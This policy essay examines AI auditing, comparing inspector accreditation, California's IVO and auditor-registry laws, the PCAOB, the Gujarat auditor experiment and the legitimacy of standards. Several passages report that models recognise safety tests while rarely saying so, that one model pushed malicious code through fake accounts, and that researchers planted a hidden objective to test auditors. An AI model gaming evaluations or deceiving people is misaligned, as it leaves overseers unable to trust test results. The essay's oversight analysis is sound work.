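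Inspectors can't rely on a model's output to show whether it has recognized a test. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that, in British tests, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but mentioned this in only 2.3% of interactions. Its predecessor identified them 72% of the time and mentioned it in 11%. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that test awareness in Chinese models rose within a few months from near zero to close to American levels. China's prescribed question banks may therefore face the same difficulty.

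Adding more inspectors will not solve this if they all type messages and read replies, because a model that recognises one such test will probably recognise the others. This is the same shared blind spot as in the chatbot example. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that test awareness increasingly affects black-box evaluations for dangers such as deception, and that evaluators need access to a model's inner workings. Apollo would benefit from better access because it carries out such evaluations, but Anthropic's 43% figure did come from evidence about a model's inner workings. Records of real use are another check, since they show how a model behaves with customers, whether or not it suspects a test.

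A second inspection can show that a question is still open when a single report could have presented it as settled. For example, during a British test in July, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to press its maintainer to accept it. AISI (2026) and Anthropic independently investigated why, and both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), they disagreed about whether newer models had behaved better because of better training or because they realised they were in a test. Better training would make the newer models safer to use, but if they recognised the test, they may only be harder to evaluate.

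### Comparable results and duplicate bills

Disagreement is useful to investigators, but a buyer who wants to compare two products needs results from the same test, such as the formula that New York's Local Law 144 prescribes for hiring tools. In June, after the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its Fable 5 model, Gillian Hadfield complained in *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (Washington Examiner, 2026) that there was no neutral way to settle whether the model was too dangerous to sell. Anthropic argued that rival models could do the same things, and a common test could have confirmed or refuted that claim.

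Inspectors can also disagree because they mean different things by a word such as "fair". COMPAS is software that predicts whether defendants will commit further crimes. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, ProPublica reported in 2016 that COMPAS rated black defendants as more likely to reoffend than white ones, even after controlling for earlier crimes, age and sex. The software's maker replied that defendants with the same score reoffended at similar rates, whatever their race. Both measures are reasonable, but a company free to choose its inspector would choose one who used the second. Whoever writes a common standard would at least have to choose between them openly.

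Several inspections also cost more than one, and whether they are worth the extra money depends on how much their methods differ. Suppose one chatbot in ten is dangerously flawed and a flawed one does $5 million of harm. With the miss rates used earlier, a single inspection leaves an expected harm of $150,000 per chatbot. Requiring a pass from each of three independent inspectors reduces this to $13,500, so the two extra inspections are worth up to about $68,000 each, before counting the cost of false alarms. If the three inspectors share a blind spot, the expected harm is still about $101,000, and each extra inspection is worth only about $25,000.

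A company that sells in many countries may have to pay for repeated inspections that find nothing new, and the cost would be harder on a small chatbot company than on Google. *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2025) cites medicines as a warning. Countries' differing drug standards have led to unnecessary duplication and harmed consumers, especially in poorer countries. The paper argues that the spread of inconsistent AI standards is already harmful because it divides experts' efforts and prevents any good method from becoming the usual one.

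### Keeping the test up to date

A common test is useful only if someone can write a good one. Hadfield's main argument for private verifiers is that "the tests don't exist yet". Inspectors can learn a lot by attacking a model, but nobody can say how much testing is enough to call it safe. Hadfield thinks that more money alone for the government's testing centre would not solve this, and that a paying market would draw investment and talent into the science of measurement. She helped develop the IVO model, so she is not a neutral judge of it.

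Hadfield's premise is right, but the conclusion doesn't fully follow from it. According to Fathom's workshop summary, evaluators typically test a system on a handful of prompts, while real failures can emerge after hundreds of turns of conversation. This applies directly to the phone company, and an official test written today might well write the short test into law. But a market funds the tests that clients want to buy, and a company may not want a better way of finding its faults. The government could pay for research into tests directly and publish the results for every inspector to use. Hadfield's argument is stronger for the compulsory federal draft than for California's voluntary scheme.

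The California Chamber of Commerce objected to a single author for a different reason. Its complaint about the seven-member commission in an earlier version of SB 813 was partly about expertise. The Chamber had some grounds for this, because only one member, an academic, had to have experience of AI safety research. The other seats were for two AI businesses, representatives of civil society and workers, the head of the accountancy board and the attorney general. The Chamber preferred established standards organisations, which bring together thousands of experts in specialised committees "over many years".

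An ISO standard usually takes about three years to write, which is a serious drawback because the commission would have had to review its standards at least annually. The Chamber had a stronger point when it asked whether the commission would have to follow the state's normal rule-making procedure, with public comment and court review. That procedure might have made an annual revision hard to finish within the year, but skipping it would have let seven people change, with little warning, a test that companies depended on. The dispute ended when the legislature removed the commission from the bill.

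Manheim and colleagues propose a permanent audit standards board for AI. They point to accounting, aviation, nuclear power and medicines, where independent bodies maintain public standards. The board would keep revising the rules for how auditors examine AI systems, rather than write one fixed test. Auditors would look at how a company builds and manages a system as well as at the finished product. The board would also try to improve the industry's attitude to safety, as regulators do in aviation.

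Their case rests on how quickly AI systems change. In less than a year, ChatGPT got a new underlying model, then the ability to interpret images, then the ability to make them. A model can also become more dangerous without changing, when other people build new tools around it. And any fixed set of test questions can leak. OpenAI had undisclosed access to many of the questions and answers in FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark made by the research group Epoch AI. Manheim and colleagues warn that even if a company never trains on such questions, it can use them to choose which version of a model to release, which makes the score less meaningful.

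A board of this kind could combine common rules with competing inspectors, but it would have its own risks. If the board overlooked a type of harm, every inspector following its rules might miss that harm too. Industry could also gain influence over the board, as Manheim and colleagues say has happened with the regulation of medicines. The board should therefore let inspectors use methods it hasn't approved, and let outsiders like the West Virginia engineers challenge its results.

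For the phone company's chatbot, the board could require every inspector to include the same 100 conversations among the 300. The board would keep these shared conversations secret, replace them every quarter and publish the old ones. Each inspector would write the other 200. Parents could compare chatbots on the shared set, though only roughly, since passing all 100 conversations rules out only failure rates above about 3%. Companies would find it harder to prepare for the inspectors' own conversations, and those that exposed new faults could go into the next quarter's shared set. The board could also require companies to register every inspection before it began, so that a company couldn't pay for seven inspections and publish only one.

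## Accrediting inspectors and keeping them independent

On 29 September 2026, the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits their companies to outside inspection but leaves open who is fit to inspect them. (President Trump has told federal agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".) *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. A company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, and an external auditor or evaluator independently assesses the same controls. A committee of independent directors receives all the reports and makes sure faults get fixed.

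The accord creates no legal duty. Trump called it morally binding, but the White House announced no way of enforcing it, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of the terms as "police yourselves".

In early December the companies each agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for their technical controls by 31 January 2027, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The auditor has no deadline for finishing. The order is also odd, because a company could hire its auditor a month before it has standards for the auditor to check. A good auditor might spend that month warning the company that its draft was too vague, but an auditor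 who helped write the draft would later be inspecting its own work.

Desai of Schellman pointed out in November that two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. Desai wants assessors to meet minimum qualifications, disclose their commercial relationships before starting work, and have their work independently reviewed. Another commercial auditor made a similar plea in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), arguing that a credible market protects careful auditors from careless competitors who undercut them.

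Both have something to gain. Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, so a rule that required accreditation would bring it customers and shut out some of its rivals. Their criticism is still correct, because a company that only has to hire "an external auditor" can hire the cheapest. But their commercial interest is a good reason to look closely at the qualifications they propose. A security-assessment firm will tend to favour requirements it already meets, and these might exclude a research group like METR that knows much more about advanced models.

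For now, the companies apply their own criteria. Besides METR, Anthropic is working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early talks with Hugging Face. Accenture is far too large to depend on Anthropic for its income, but the two are partners in selling AI services to large companies. That gives Accenture some reason to avoid a report that would embarrass Anthropic, and the accord doesn't specify whether such a partnership affects an inspector's independence.

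### The accreditation chain

Older industries decide who qualifies through a chain of organisations, each examining the one below it. Suppose the phone company wants a certificate that a business customer in Japan will trust.

Certification starts with a published standard, such as ISO/IEC 42001 for managing AI. A certifier examines a company against that standard. An accreditation body, such as UKAS in Britain or ANAB in the United States, examines the certifier by reading its procedures, checking its staff's qualifications and watching them carry out a real audit. It accredits the certifier only for a stated scope, so a firm accredited to certify food factories isn't automatically accredited to certify AI companies. Accreditation bodies themselves follow ISO/IEC 17011.

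Finally, accreditation bodies in different countries evaluate one another and sign mutual recognition agreements. The Japanese customer can then rely on a UKAS-accredited certifier without knowing anything about British certifiers. EU law allows each member state only one national accreditation body, to stop accreditors from competing for customers. In the United States, several accreditation bodies compete.

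The accreditation body vouches for the certifier, and foreign accreditation bodies vouch for the accreditation body. None of these accreditation bodies looks at the chatbot, so a mistake in the original audit can go unnoticed at every level.

ISO/IEC 17020 sets requirements for bodies that carry out inspections, which often call for professional judgement, as with a lift or a bridge. An inspection body needs competent staff, documented methods, and records that support its findings. The 2012 edition defines three types of body by their degree of independence. A Type A body has no part in designing, making, selling, owning or using what it inspects. A Type B body is a separate unit that inspects only for its own parent organisation. A Type C body may inspect for outsiders even though its organisation also makes or supplies such items, provided that it keeps the two jobs apart. An AI developer's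 internal testing team could in principle qualify as Type B, so a customer who sees "accredited to ISO/IEC 17020" should ask which type of body did the inspection.

ISO/IEC 17065 covers bodies that certify products, processes and services. Whoever carried out the evaluation must not decide whether to grant the certificate, and the certifier must not have designed the product or advised the client on it. A firm that helped the phone company rewrite its safeguards and then certified the chatbot would probably break the rule against advising, but a certifier may explain a failed test to a client.

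ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, adds AI requirements to the general rules for certifiers of management systems. It applies to firms that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001. Their auditors have to understand AI and its risks, and the certifier has to allow enough time for the audit. This should keep out firms that know nothing about AI, though a certifier could meet every requirement and still be unable to test a chatbot well.

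### Testing the inspectors

An accreditation body can test a water laboratory by sending it a sample with a known amount of lead. If the laboratory's answer is badly wrong, the accreditor knows there is a problem without having to debate the laboratory's methods. Accreditors have no agreed equivalent for testing AI inspectors, and Krywko reports that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. An accreditor can confirm that an inspector followed its own procedure, but often can't tell whether the procedure works.

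Professional credentials do not solve this, because they mainly show that a person knows how to audit. Desai accepts that neither technical evaluators nor assurance professionals are automatically qualified to assess every part of an AI system. An accreditor would therefore have to judge the whole team.

One promising way to test inspectors is to give them an AI system with a known fault and see who finds it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to investigate it without telling them the goal. Three teams found it, but the fourth, which had no access to the model's weights or training data, did not.

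An accreditor could do the same for chatbots. Engineers could alter a copy of the phone company's chatbot so that it mishandled a disclosure of self-harm only when it came after twenty messages about something else. Inspectors would have a good chance of finding the fault if they held long conversations, but no number of single messages would reveal it.

Testing inspectors on planted faults would expose weak ones, but a pass would show only that an inspector could find that kind of fault. Real faults may be subtler. Inspectors would also prepare for the test once they knew which faults accreditors tended to plant, so the accreditor would need new ones every year. International rules allow up to five years between full accreditation decisions, with checks in between, which is too long for this work. It would make more sense to accredit an inspector for one narrow task, such as testing how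 text chatbots respond to distress, and for only a year at a time.

### California's registry and the alternatives

California regulates auditors much more lightly. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering with the state, according to the enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Auditors must pay an annual fee, list any accreditations they hold and the state laws they audit against, and describe their services in up to 500 words. They must also submit a standard operating procedure that names the standards they use and explains the basis for any claims about the accuracy of their methods, though they may redact trade secrets from it.

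The Government Operations Agency publishes this information, but the law doesn't require it to test auditors' competence before registering them. The agency must also state prominently that registration is not an endorsement. Registered auditors must assign people who collectively have the skills for the job, but the state would normally discover a breach only after a bad audit.

The rules on independence are stricter. An auditor may not evaluate its own work, or assign someone who in the previous 12 months had material responsibility at the company for the matter under audit. Nobody may seek or accept a job with the company while auditing it. Legislators dropped an earlier draft's ban on auditors joining the company for 12 months afterwards. An auditor can now sign a favourable report and apply for a job at the company a few days later, and the state would find it very hard to prove that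 the hope of a job had influenced the report.

Licensed accountants may follow their profession's rules on independence and reporting instead. If the agency finds that an accountant has broken the law, it passes the case to the California Board of Accountancy. This avoids duplicate rules, but two people doing the same AI audit could answer to different disciplinary bodies.

The agency may investigate an auditor when someone reports misconduct, and can remove the auditor from the registry after giving it a chance to respond. New York's regulator also relied on complaints, and received very few. California may have the same problem because the auditor gives its report to the audited company, which has no reason to complain if the report is lenient. The auditor's employees are the most likely source of complaints. The law sensibly bans retaliation against them and requires auditors to keep the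 evidence for their findings for ten years.

The registry is also limited, because AB 1405 defines a covered audit as narrowly as SB 813 does. A laboratory could probably run the 300 trial conversations without registering if its only purpose was to measure how the chatbot behaves.

The United States supervises the auditors of public companies much more closely. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other services. Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal the following year. In 2002 Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) and banned auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit.

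The PCAOB registers audit firms, writes auditing standards, and can fine or bar a firm. It also reviews finished audits, every year for the largest firms and at least every three years for most others. Its staff found that the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion in 46% of the audits they reviewed in 2023 and 39% in 2024. The board picks many risky audits, so these are not average failure rates, but a registry that waited for complaints would have found very few of these problems.

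A similar board for AI could check whether an inspector's transcripts supported its conclusions and whether the inspector had left out bad results. It would have to recruit from the same small pool of experts as the inspectors and developers. It would also need political support. In 2025 House Republicans tried to abolish the PCAOB and move its work to the Securities and Exchange Commission, even though the board had operated for more than 20 years and had funding from a levy on public companies.

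Under the PCAOB, a company's directors still choose the auditor and the company still pays. The Federation of American Scientists proposes to end this for AI with a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, collect fees from developers that opt in, and assign an auditor to each audit. It argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent and less able to rely on their own expertise, so Congress should have the government supervise private auditors rather than do all the auditing itself. But a president who can pressure an agency could also pressure the clearinghouse, for instance to send a hostile auditor to a disfavoured company. Assigning auditors by public lottery would make this harder.

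| Design | How an inspector gets in | Who checks its work | Who chooses and pays it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB 1405 registry, California | It files information and pays a fee | The state, after a complaint | Usually the audited company |
| IVO designation, California | It meets the state's criteria on expertise and independence | The state, under procedures due by 2028 | The audited company, if it wants an audit |
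| PCAOB, United States | It registers with the board | The board, which regularly inspects finished audits | The audited company, through its directors |
| Clearinghouse, proposed | It earns accreditation | The clearinghouse, with government oversight | The clearinghouse chooses, and industry fees pay |
| Notified bodies, European Union | A national authority assesses and designates it | The national authority | The manufacturer |

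Connecticut's consumer-protection department may approve up to five IVOs in a smaller pilot lasting several years, according to AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*. Their certificates would give companies some protection in court, but not complete protection. With at most five inspectors, the department could reread a good share of their audits if it had staff who understood them.

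### How a notified body missed the PIP fraud

European governments assess notified bodies before they start work, but California auditors face no such assessment. The case of the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) showed that assessing inspectors can give little protection against a manufacturer that lies.

PIP made breast implants and sold them in dozens of countries. It had approval to use a medical-grade silicone gel, but for years it filled most of its implants with a cheaper industrial gel. A German notified body, TÜV Rheinland, had certified PIP's quality system, which allowed PIP to sell throughout the European Union. TÜV Rheinland visited the company eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. PIP's staff hid the industrial gel before the inspectors arrived. TÜV Rheinland never ordered tests on the implants or examined the company's business records,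 according to the EU's Court of Justice.

French surgeons noticed that the implants were rupturing unusually often. In March 2010 the French medicines regulator inspected the factory and discovered the fraud. By then, several hundred thousand women had the implants. A court sentenced the founder, Jean-Claude Mas, to four years in prison.

TÜV Rheinland said, correctly, that PIP had deceived it too. But lawyers for one of the women argued that invoices and delivery notes would have shown that PIP was not using the approved gel. In 2017 the Court of Justice ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records, though they had to act if they saw signs of a problem. But in 2021 a Paris appeal court found that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent. The EU has since tightened its rules, and notified bodies for medical devices must now make at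 least one surprise visit every five years.

Better-qualified inspectors would not have caught PIP if they had followed the same procedure, because PIP knew when inspectors were coming and controlled what they saw. A phone company could do the same by running a more cautious version of its chatbot during the inspection. To prevent this, the inspector could hold some of the conversations through ordinary customer accounts on unannounced dates. It could also check what the company said against its bills from the model's developer, which would show which model the app had been using.

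PIP's choice of a German inspector also shows a risk of mutual recognition. French patients relied on an inspector that the German authorities had designated and were responsible for supervising. If one country supervises its inspectors badly, companies anywhere in the system can hire them.

### Who pays the inspector

PIP paid TÜV Rheinland, as manufacturers normally pay notified bodies. California allows the same arrangement for its IVOs. Under SB 813 as enacted, an IVO may take payment at "reasonable market rates" from the company it assesses, but neither the payment nor its amount may depend on the result. This rule is one of the criteria the state agency must consider when it decides who qualifies. Each year, IVOs must also report any funding changes that affect their independence.

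The rule bans bonuses for a pass, the crudest kind of corruption, but it can't remove an inspector's hope of keeping the client. Suppose an inspector makes a profit of $50,000 a year from the phone company and could keep the work for another five years. If a critical report raises the chance of losing the client from 10% to 50%, honesty costs the inspector an expected $100,000 (40% of $250,000), even though its contract is legal. This influence is also harder to detect than OpenAI's free computing credits for METR, which the public could see, because nobody can see an inspector deciding to leave a paragraph out.

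An AI Frontiers essay calls this the main flaw in the IVO model. The essay wrongly reports that SB 813 failed, but its objection applies equally to the version that passed and to the federal FRONTIER Act, which would require large developers to hire licensed IVOs.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how much inspectors' independence matters comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required plants likely to pollute heavily to have a yearly environmental audit. The pollution regulator approved the auditors and could revoke their approval, but each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

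Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues tested a different system with the regulator's help and reported the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They randomly moved about half of 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat to the new system for 2009 and 2010. The rest continued to hire their own auditors.

Under the new system, the researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random. They paid the auditors from a central fund, at a flat fee high enough to cover a proper audit. Independent technicians then did "back-checks", repeating the measurements at a random sample of plants. In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the back-checks more closely earned more.

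Under the old system, auditors hired by the plants reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulate matter (soot and dust). The technicians' measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' false readings were just below the limit, as if they had started with the limit and worked backwards. Across all the pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings wrongly showed a plant to be within the law.

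The new system cut these false passes by about 80%, which would lower the rate from 29% to roughly 6%. Some auditors worked under both systems at once, and they reported more honestly when the plant was not their customer, so the improvement did not come simply from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

The plants also cut their emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, a modest amount compared with the differences between plants. The worst polluters made the biggest cuts. They had the most to fear because the regulator saved its harshest penalties, such as closing a plant, for extreme violations. Honest reports probably helped because the regulator was ready to act on them. The regulator reformed its audit rules in 2015 after seeing the results.

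The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much each contributed. Random assignment might do little without back-checks, because an auditor with guaranteed work could still save money by inventing the readings. A government that adopted only the central fund would be relying on evidence from a much larger reform.

### Pooled funds and assigned inspectors for AI

California could adapt the Gujarat system to chatbots fairly easily. Companies whose chatbots talk to teenagers would pay into a fund based on their number of users, and the state would draw each company's inspector by lot. A company could no longer punish a critical inspector, because the inspector's chance of future work wouldn't depend on what it reported.

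Back-checks would also be affordable. Suppose a chatbot fails 5% of the time, but an inspector reports no failures in 300 conversations. A second team that runs 60 new conversations of the same kind has about a 58% chance of finding three or more failures. If the true failure rate were 1%, that chance would be only about 2%. One bad back-check could be an accident, but repeated ones would soon expose an inspector that invented its results for several clients. Companies would have to preserve the tested version of the chatbot for a few months so that the second team could use it.

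Measuring a chatbot, however, is harder than measuring smoke. In Gujarat everyone agreed on the pollutants, the limits and how to sample a chimney. Two honest inspectors of an AI system could disagree about whether a reply to a sad teenager was adequate, and paying them to match the back-check would teach them to copy the second team's opinions. Accuracy bonuses should therefore cover only questions with a clear answer, such as whether the chatbot offered to connect the user with a human.

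The most advanced developers pose a different problem because there are few of them and few people who can inspect them. If only three inspectors could do the work, each of the accord's six signatories would have a one-in-three chance of drawing the same one again the next year. A random draw would still weaken the link between a friendly report and future business. But one inspector might know biology and another cybersecurity, so the state would have to draw separately for each subject to avoid sending the wrong team.

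Developers would also object, reasonably, to showing their most valuable secrets to a firm they had not chosen, perhaps one that also worked for a competitor. They could have the right to reject one name per draw, as lawyers can reject some jurors, and to insist that inspectors work on the developer's premises. A right to reject every name would let developers choose their own inspectors again.

A more serious weakness of the Federation of American Scientists' opt-in fee is that developers with good safety records might join to prove it while those with the most to hide stayed out. The clearinghouse would also have to keep its members happy, because they could stop paying. A compulsory fee would avoid both problems, as it does for the PCAOB, but Congress would have to impose it.

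Congress considered a similar idea in 2010, after the financial crisis, when the Senate voted to have a public board assign credit-rating agencies to certain complex securities. The final law ordered a study first, and the Securities and Exchange Commission never set up the system. Companies that benefit from choosing their own inspectors will fight hard to keep doing so.

### Making insurers pay for mistakes

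AI Frontiers proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance and letting the insurers choose the inspectors. Insurers would have a financial reason to choose well, because one that hired a careless inspector would underestimate the risk, set its premiums too low, and have to pay for the accidents.

This has worked for some dangerous machines. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in Connecticut in 1866, sent engineers to examine boilers before and after insuring them. Boilers exploded often enough for the company to learn which faults mattered, and the company could afford to pay for the damage from one explosion.

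Chatbots used by thousands of businesses might suit the same approach. If some phone companies faced more successful claims than others, insurers could try to find out why and set their premiums accordingly. But, like AIUC, an insurer would lose nothing when a harmed family never made a claim. It might also save money by hiring good lawyers instead of good inspectors. Insurers also seem unsure how to price AI risks. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that several large insurers had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some policies.

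Insurance works poorly for the worst dangers because policies cap what the insurer can lose. Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance each year of contributing to a $20 billion disaster, and the developer's policy pays out at most $1 billion. The public's expected loss is $20 million a year, while the insurer's is $1 million. An inspection that halved the risk would be worth $10 million a year to the public but only $500,000 to the insurer. If it cost $2 million, the insurer would rationally refuse to pay for it. It might also be hard to prove in court that the model caused the disaster, which would lower the insurer's expected loss further.

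A higher compulsory limit would help, but insurers might then refuse to sell policies, and a developer that could not buy one could not operate legally. The United States faced this problem with nuclear power. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, each reactor's owner now buys about $500 million of private insurance, and if an accident's damages exceed that, all the owners must contribute to a shared pool. The insurance and the pool together provide roughly $16 billion, and the law limits the owners' liability beyond that. The pool gives each owner some reason to care about the others' safety. A government regulator also inspects the reactors with its own staff, because insurers and owners still wouldn't bear the full cost of a very large accident.

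## Whose authority stands behind a standard

Congress limited what nuclear operators must pay after an accident, and in doing so decided how much of the risk the public would bear. Voters who disliked that decision could try to replace the people who made it. The people who write AI standards make similar decisions about risk, and many of them have never faced an election.

### One threshold and two kinds of mistake

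Suppose the phone company's chatbot scores every conversation for signs of distress and alerts a staff member when the score passes a threshold. Teenagers have 2 million conversations a year with it, and 20,000 of these involve self-harm. The engineers can offer two settings.

| Setting | Self-harm conversations missed | Other conversations sent to staff by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Low threshold: catches 99%, wrongly flags 5% of the rest | 200 | 99,000 |
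| High threshold: catches 95%, wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest | 1,000 | 9,900 |

The low threshold catches 800 more conversations about self-harm but raises 89,100 more false alarms, about 111 for each additional conversation caught. In a false alarm, a stranger reads a teenager's private messages, perhaps about a debt or a boyfriend, and some teenagers will stop confiding in the chatbot if they learn of this. Engineers can measure both error rates, but they can't measure how many intrusions are justified to reach one more teenager in time. Anyone who writes a standard requiring a 99% catch rate has judged that at least 111 are.

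The author also decides who bears the remaining risk. Suppose 2,000 of the 20,000 conversations are in heavy slang, and these account for 400 of the 1,000 that the high threshold misses. The chatbot then misses 20% of the conversations in slang and about 3% of the others, but still meets a standard that requires it to catch 95% overall. A separate pass mark for each group would protect the teenagers who write in slang, but the company might have to accept many more false alarms to reach it.

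Legislators often leave such questions open. The EU's AI Act requires the risk that remains in a high-risk system to be "acceptable". According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the July 2026 version of SB 813 would have told a state commission to write criteria for whether a system's risk was "appropriate", given its purpose, the people it affects and the severity of the possible harm. These factors are sensible, but the commission would still have had to choose between the two thresholds.

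### Three grounds for accepting a standard

People who disagree with a threshold might still accept it for one of three reasons. They, or someone they elected, may have agreed to let its author decide. The author may have followed a fair procedure, in which those affected could see the proposal, object and get an answer. Or the standard may work well. Political scientists call these input, throughput and output legitimacy.

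| Author | Consent or election | Fair procedure | Good results |
|---|---|---|---|
| University | None from the public | Often publishes data and methods, and may let companies answer draft findings | Others can check the work, but many academic tests lack evidence that they measure the right thing |
| Civil-society group | From its members, if it has any | Varies, because each group sets its own rules | METR found facts that Anthropic had not published, but has little power to get faults fixed |
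| Professional body | From its members or their national organisations | Usually publishes drafts, invites comments and holds votes | Good at checking procedures, weaker at judging how AI behaves |
| Regulator | Indirect, through elected politicians | Public comment and court review, where the law requires them | New York's audits were comparable, but few employers published them |

Companies that hire METR or buy an AIUC-1 certificate consent to the standard for themselves, not for the people at risk. The phone company can choose an inspector who prefers the high threshold, and the 800 teenagers whose messages go unnoticed have no say. A trade union has a better claim to speak for others because its members can vote out its leaders. Teenagers did not choose a donor-funded charity to speak for them, however well it may understand them.

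Good results are the best argument for universities and specialist non-profits, which may know more than any regulator. But as the threshold example shows, people have to agree on which result they want before they can say whether a standard achieved it. A parent might call the low threshold a success while a privacy campaigner calls it a failure. Results are also of little help with rare disasters such as biological attacks, because nobody can count the ones a standard prevented. Whoever writes standards for these dangers therefore has to rely more on consent and procedure.

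Procedure is the source of authority that private authors can most easily improve. Stanford's transparency researchers gave companies a week to respond to their draft scores, but didn't give the people who use those companies' products a similar chance. A university writing the chatbot standard could publish both thresholds, explain its choice and invite comments from teenagers, parents and counsellors before anyone used the standard. People who lost the argument would then have a better reason to accept the outcome, though the university would still lack a public mandate.

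### The European AI committee

The case against private standard-setting is strongest where a private committee's text has legal effects. CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies, gave the work on the AI Act to a joint committee called JTC 21. Its members do not answer to voters, a democratic deficit that regulatory markets are meant to fix. For a long time, outsiders could not even find out who the members were.

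Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, tried to identify them from LinkedIn profiles and other public sources for its investigation *Bias baked in* (2025). It found 143 people who appeared to be involved, of whom 55% worked for companies (54 people) or consultancies (24). Another 23 (16%) came from universities and think tanks, and 13 (9%) from civil society. The list was incomplete, since the European Commission told the group that more than 200 experts were taking part, and people who mention their committee work on LinkedIn may not be typical.

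In January 2025 the European Commission acknowledged that industry still made up the majority of participants. But in its February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, it said that civil-society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. It cited a questionnaire that a committee task group had launched in March 2025.

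The two counts may differ because membership changed, but they could also differ because consultants were classified differently. If the 24 consultants in the earlier sample had called themselves independent, industry's share would have fallen from 55% to 38% without anyone joining or leaving. A consultant may have no client in the AI industry or may be working for Microsoft, and consultants do not have to declare publicly whose interests they represent. The questionnaire's results are on an online platform that requires a login, so the public cannot check how consultants were classified. Neither figure is reliable enough to show who has the majority.

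Counting participants would not show who has the most influence, because experts from a company with offices in several countries can join several national delegations. One anonymous participant told Corporate Europe Observatory about people from seven countries who voiced similar opinions and turned out to have the same line manager. Someone else, who works on a national committee, said that at most five people actually write the standards. These are anecdotes from people with grievances, but they are believable because national standards bodies vote on the final drafts, and companies are well represented on the national committees whose membership is public. In the Netherlands, 30 of the 52 listed members came from industry, and in Britain only two of 89 came from civil society.

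Industry influence can affect the content of a standard. ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, treats risk mainly as risk to the organisation, whereas the AI Act covers risks to people's health, safety and rights. Under ISO/IEC 42001, the phone company would count the 800 missed conversations only to the extent that they harmed the company, for example through lawsuits or lost customers. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, American technology companies pushed to use the standard for the AI Act's rules on quality management, and the dispute delayed that work by more than a year. The Commission ruled ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable, partly because of how it defines risk. This was a success for public oversight, though a committee with more patients, workers and consumers might have raised the problem years earlier.

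Companies need to take part because they know how the systems work and will have to follow the standard. Corporate Europe Observatory wanted the committee to adopt rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission replied that this would exclude every company that provides AI systems and deprive the committee of expertise. The Commission has a point about exclusion, but a public list of each expert's employer and clients would not exclude anyone.

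### Paying to read the law

New York's formula for hiring software is free to read on a government website. ISO, the IEC and the European bodies usually sell their standards and use the income to support their work. The price matters little to a large company, but it might deter a parent who wants to know what a certificate means or a charity comparing a dozen standards.

In 2016, in a case about defective crushed rock in an Irish building, the EU's Court of Justice held that harmonised standards form part of EU law. Two non-profits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, later asked the Commission for free copies of four standards, mostly on toy safety. The Commission refused in order to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests, and a lower court agreed. On 5 March 2024 the Court of Justice overruled both. It reasoned that people must be able to read the law to know their rights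 and obligations, and found an overriding public interest in disclosing the four standards. *Is it really all about the money*, a legal commentary by Kanevskaia, calls the decision a landmark.

The ruling has a limited effect on AI. It covers harmonised standards whose references the Commission has published in the Official Journal, and as of February 2026 no standard written for the AI Act had reached that stage. It does not make ISO/IEC 42001 free, because the Commission has not accepted that standard under the Act. It also gives people access to the rules only once they are finished, when it is too late to argue about the threshold.

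The Commission maintains that drafts, agendas and minutes are not part of EU law, and that it must normally withhold them because disclosure would harm CEN and CENELEC commercially. The committee's code of conduct also forbids participants to reveal one another's identity or employer without consent. European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho pointed out in an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, that the Court had not decided whether the public interest might also require the release of minutes and lists of participants.

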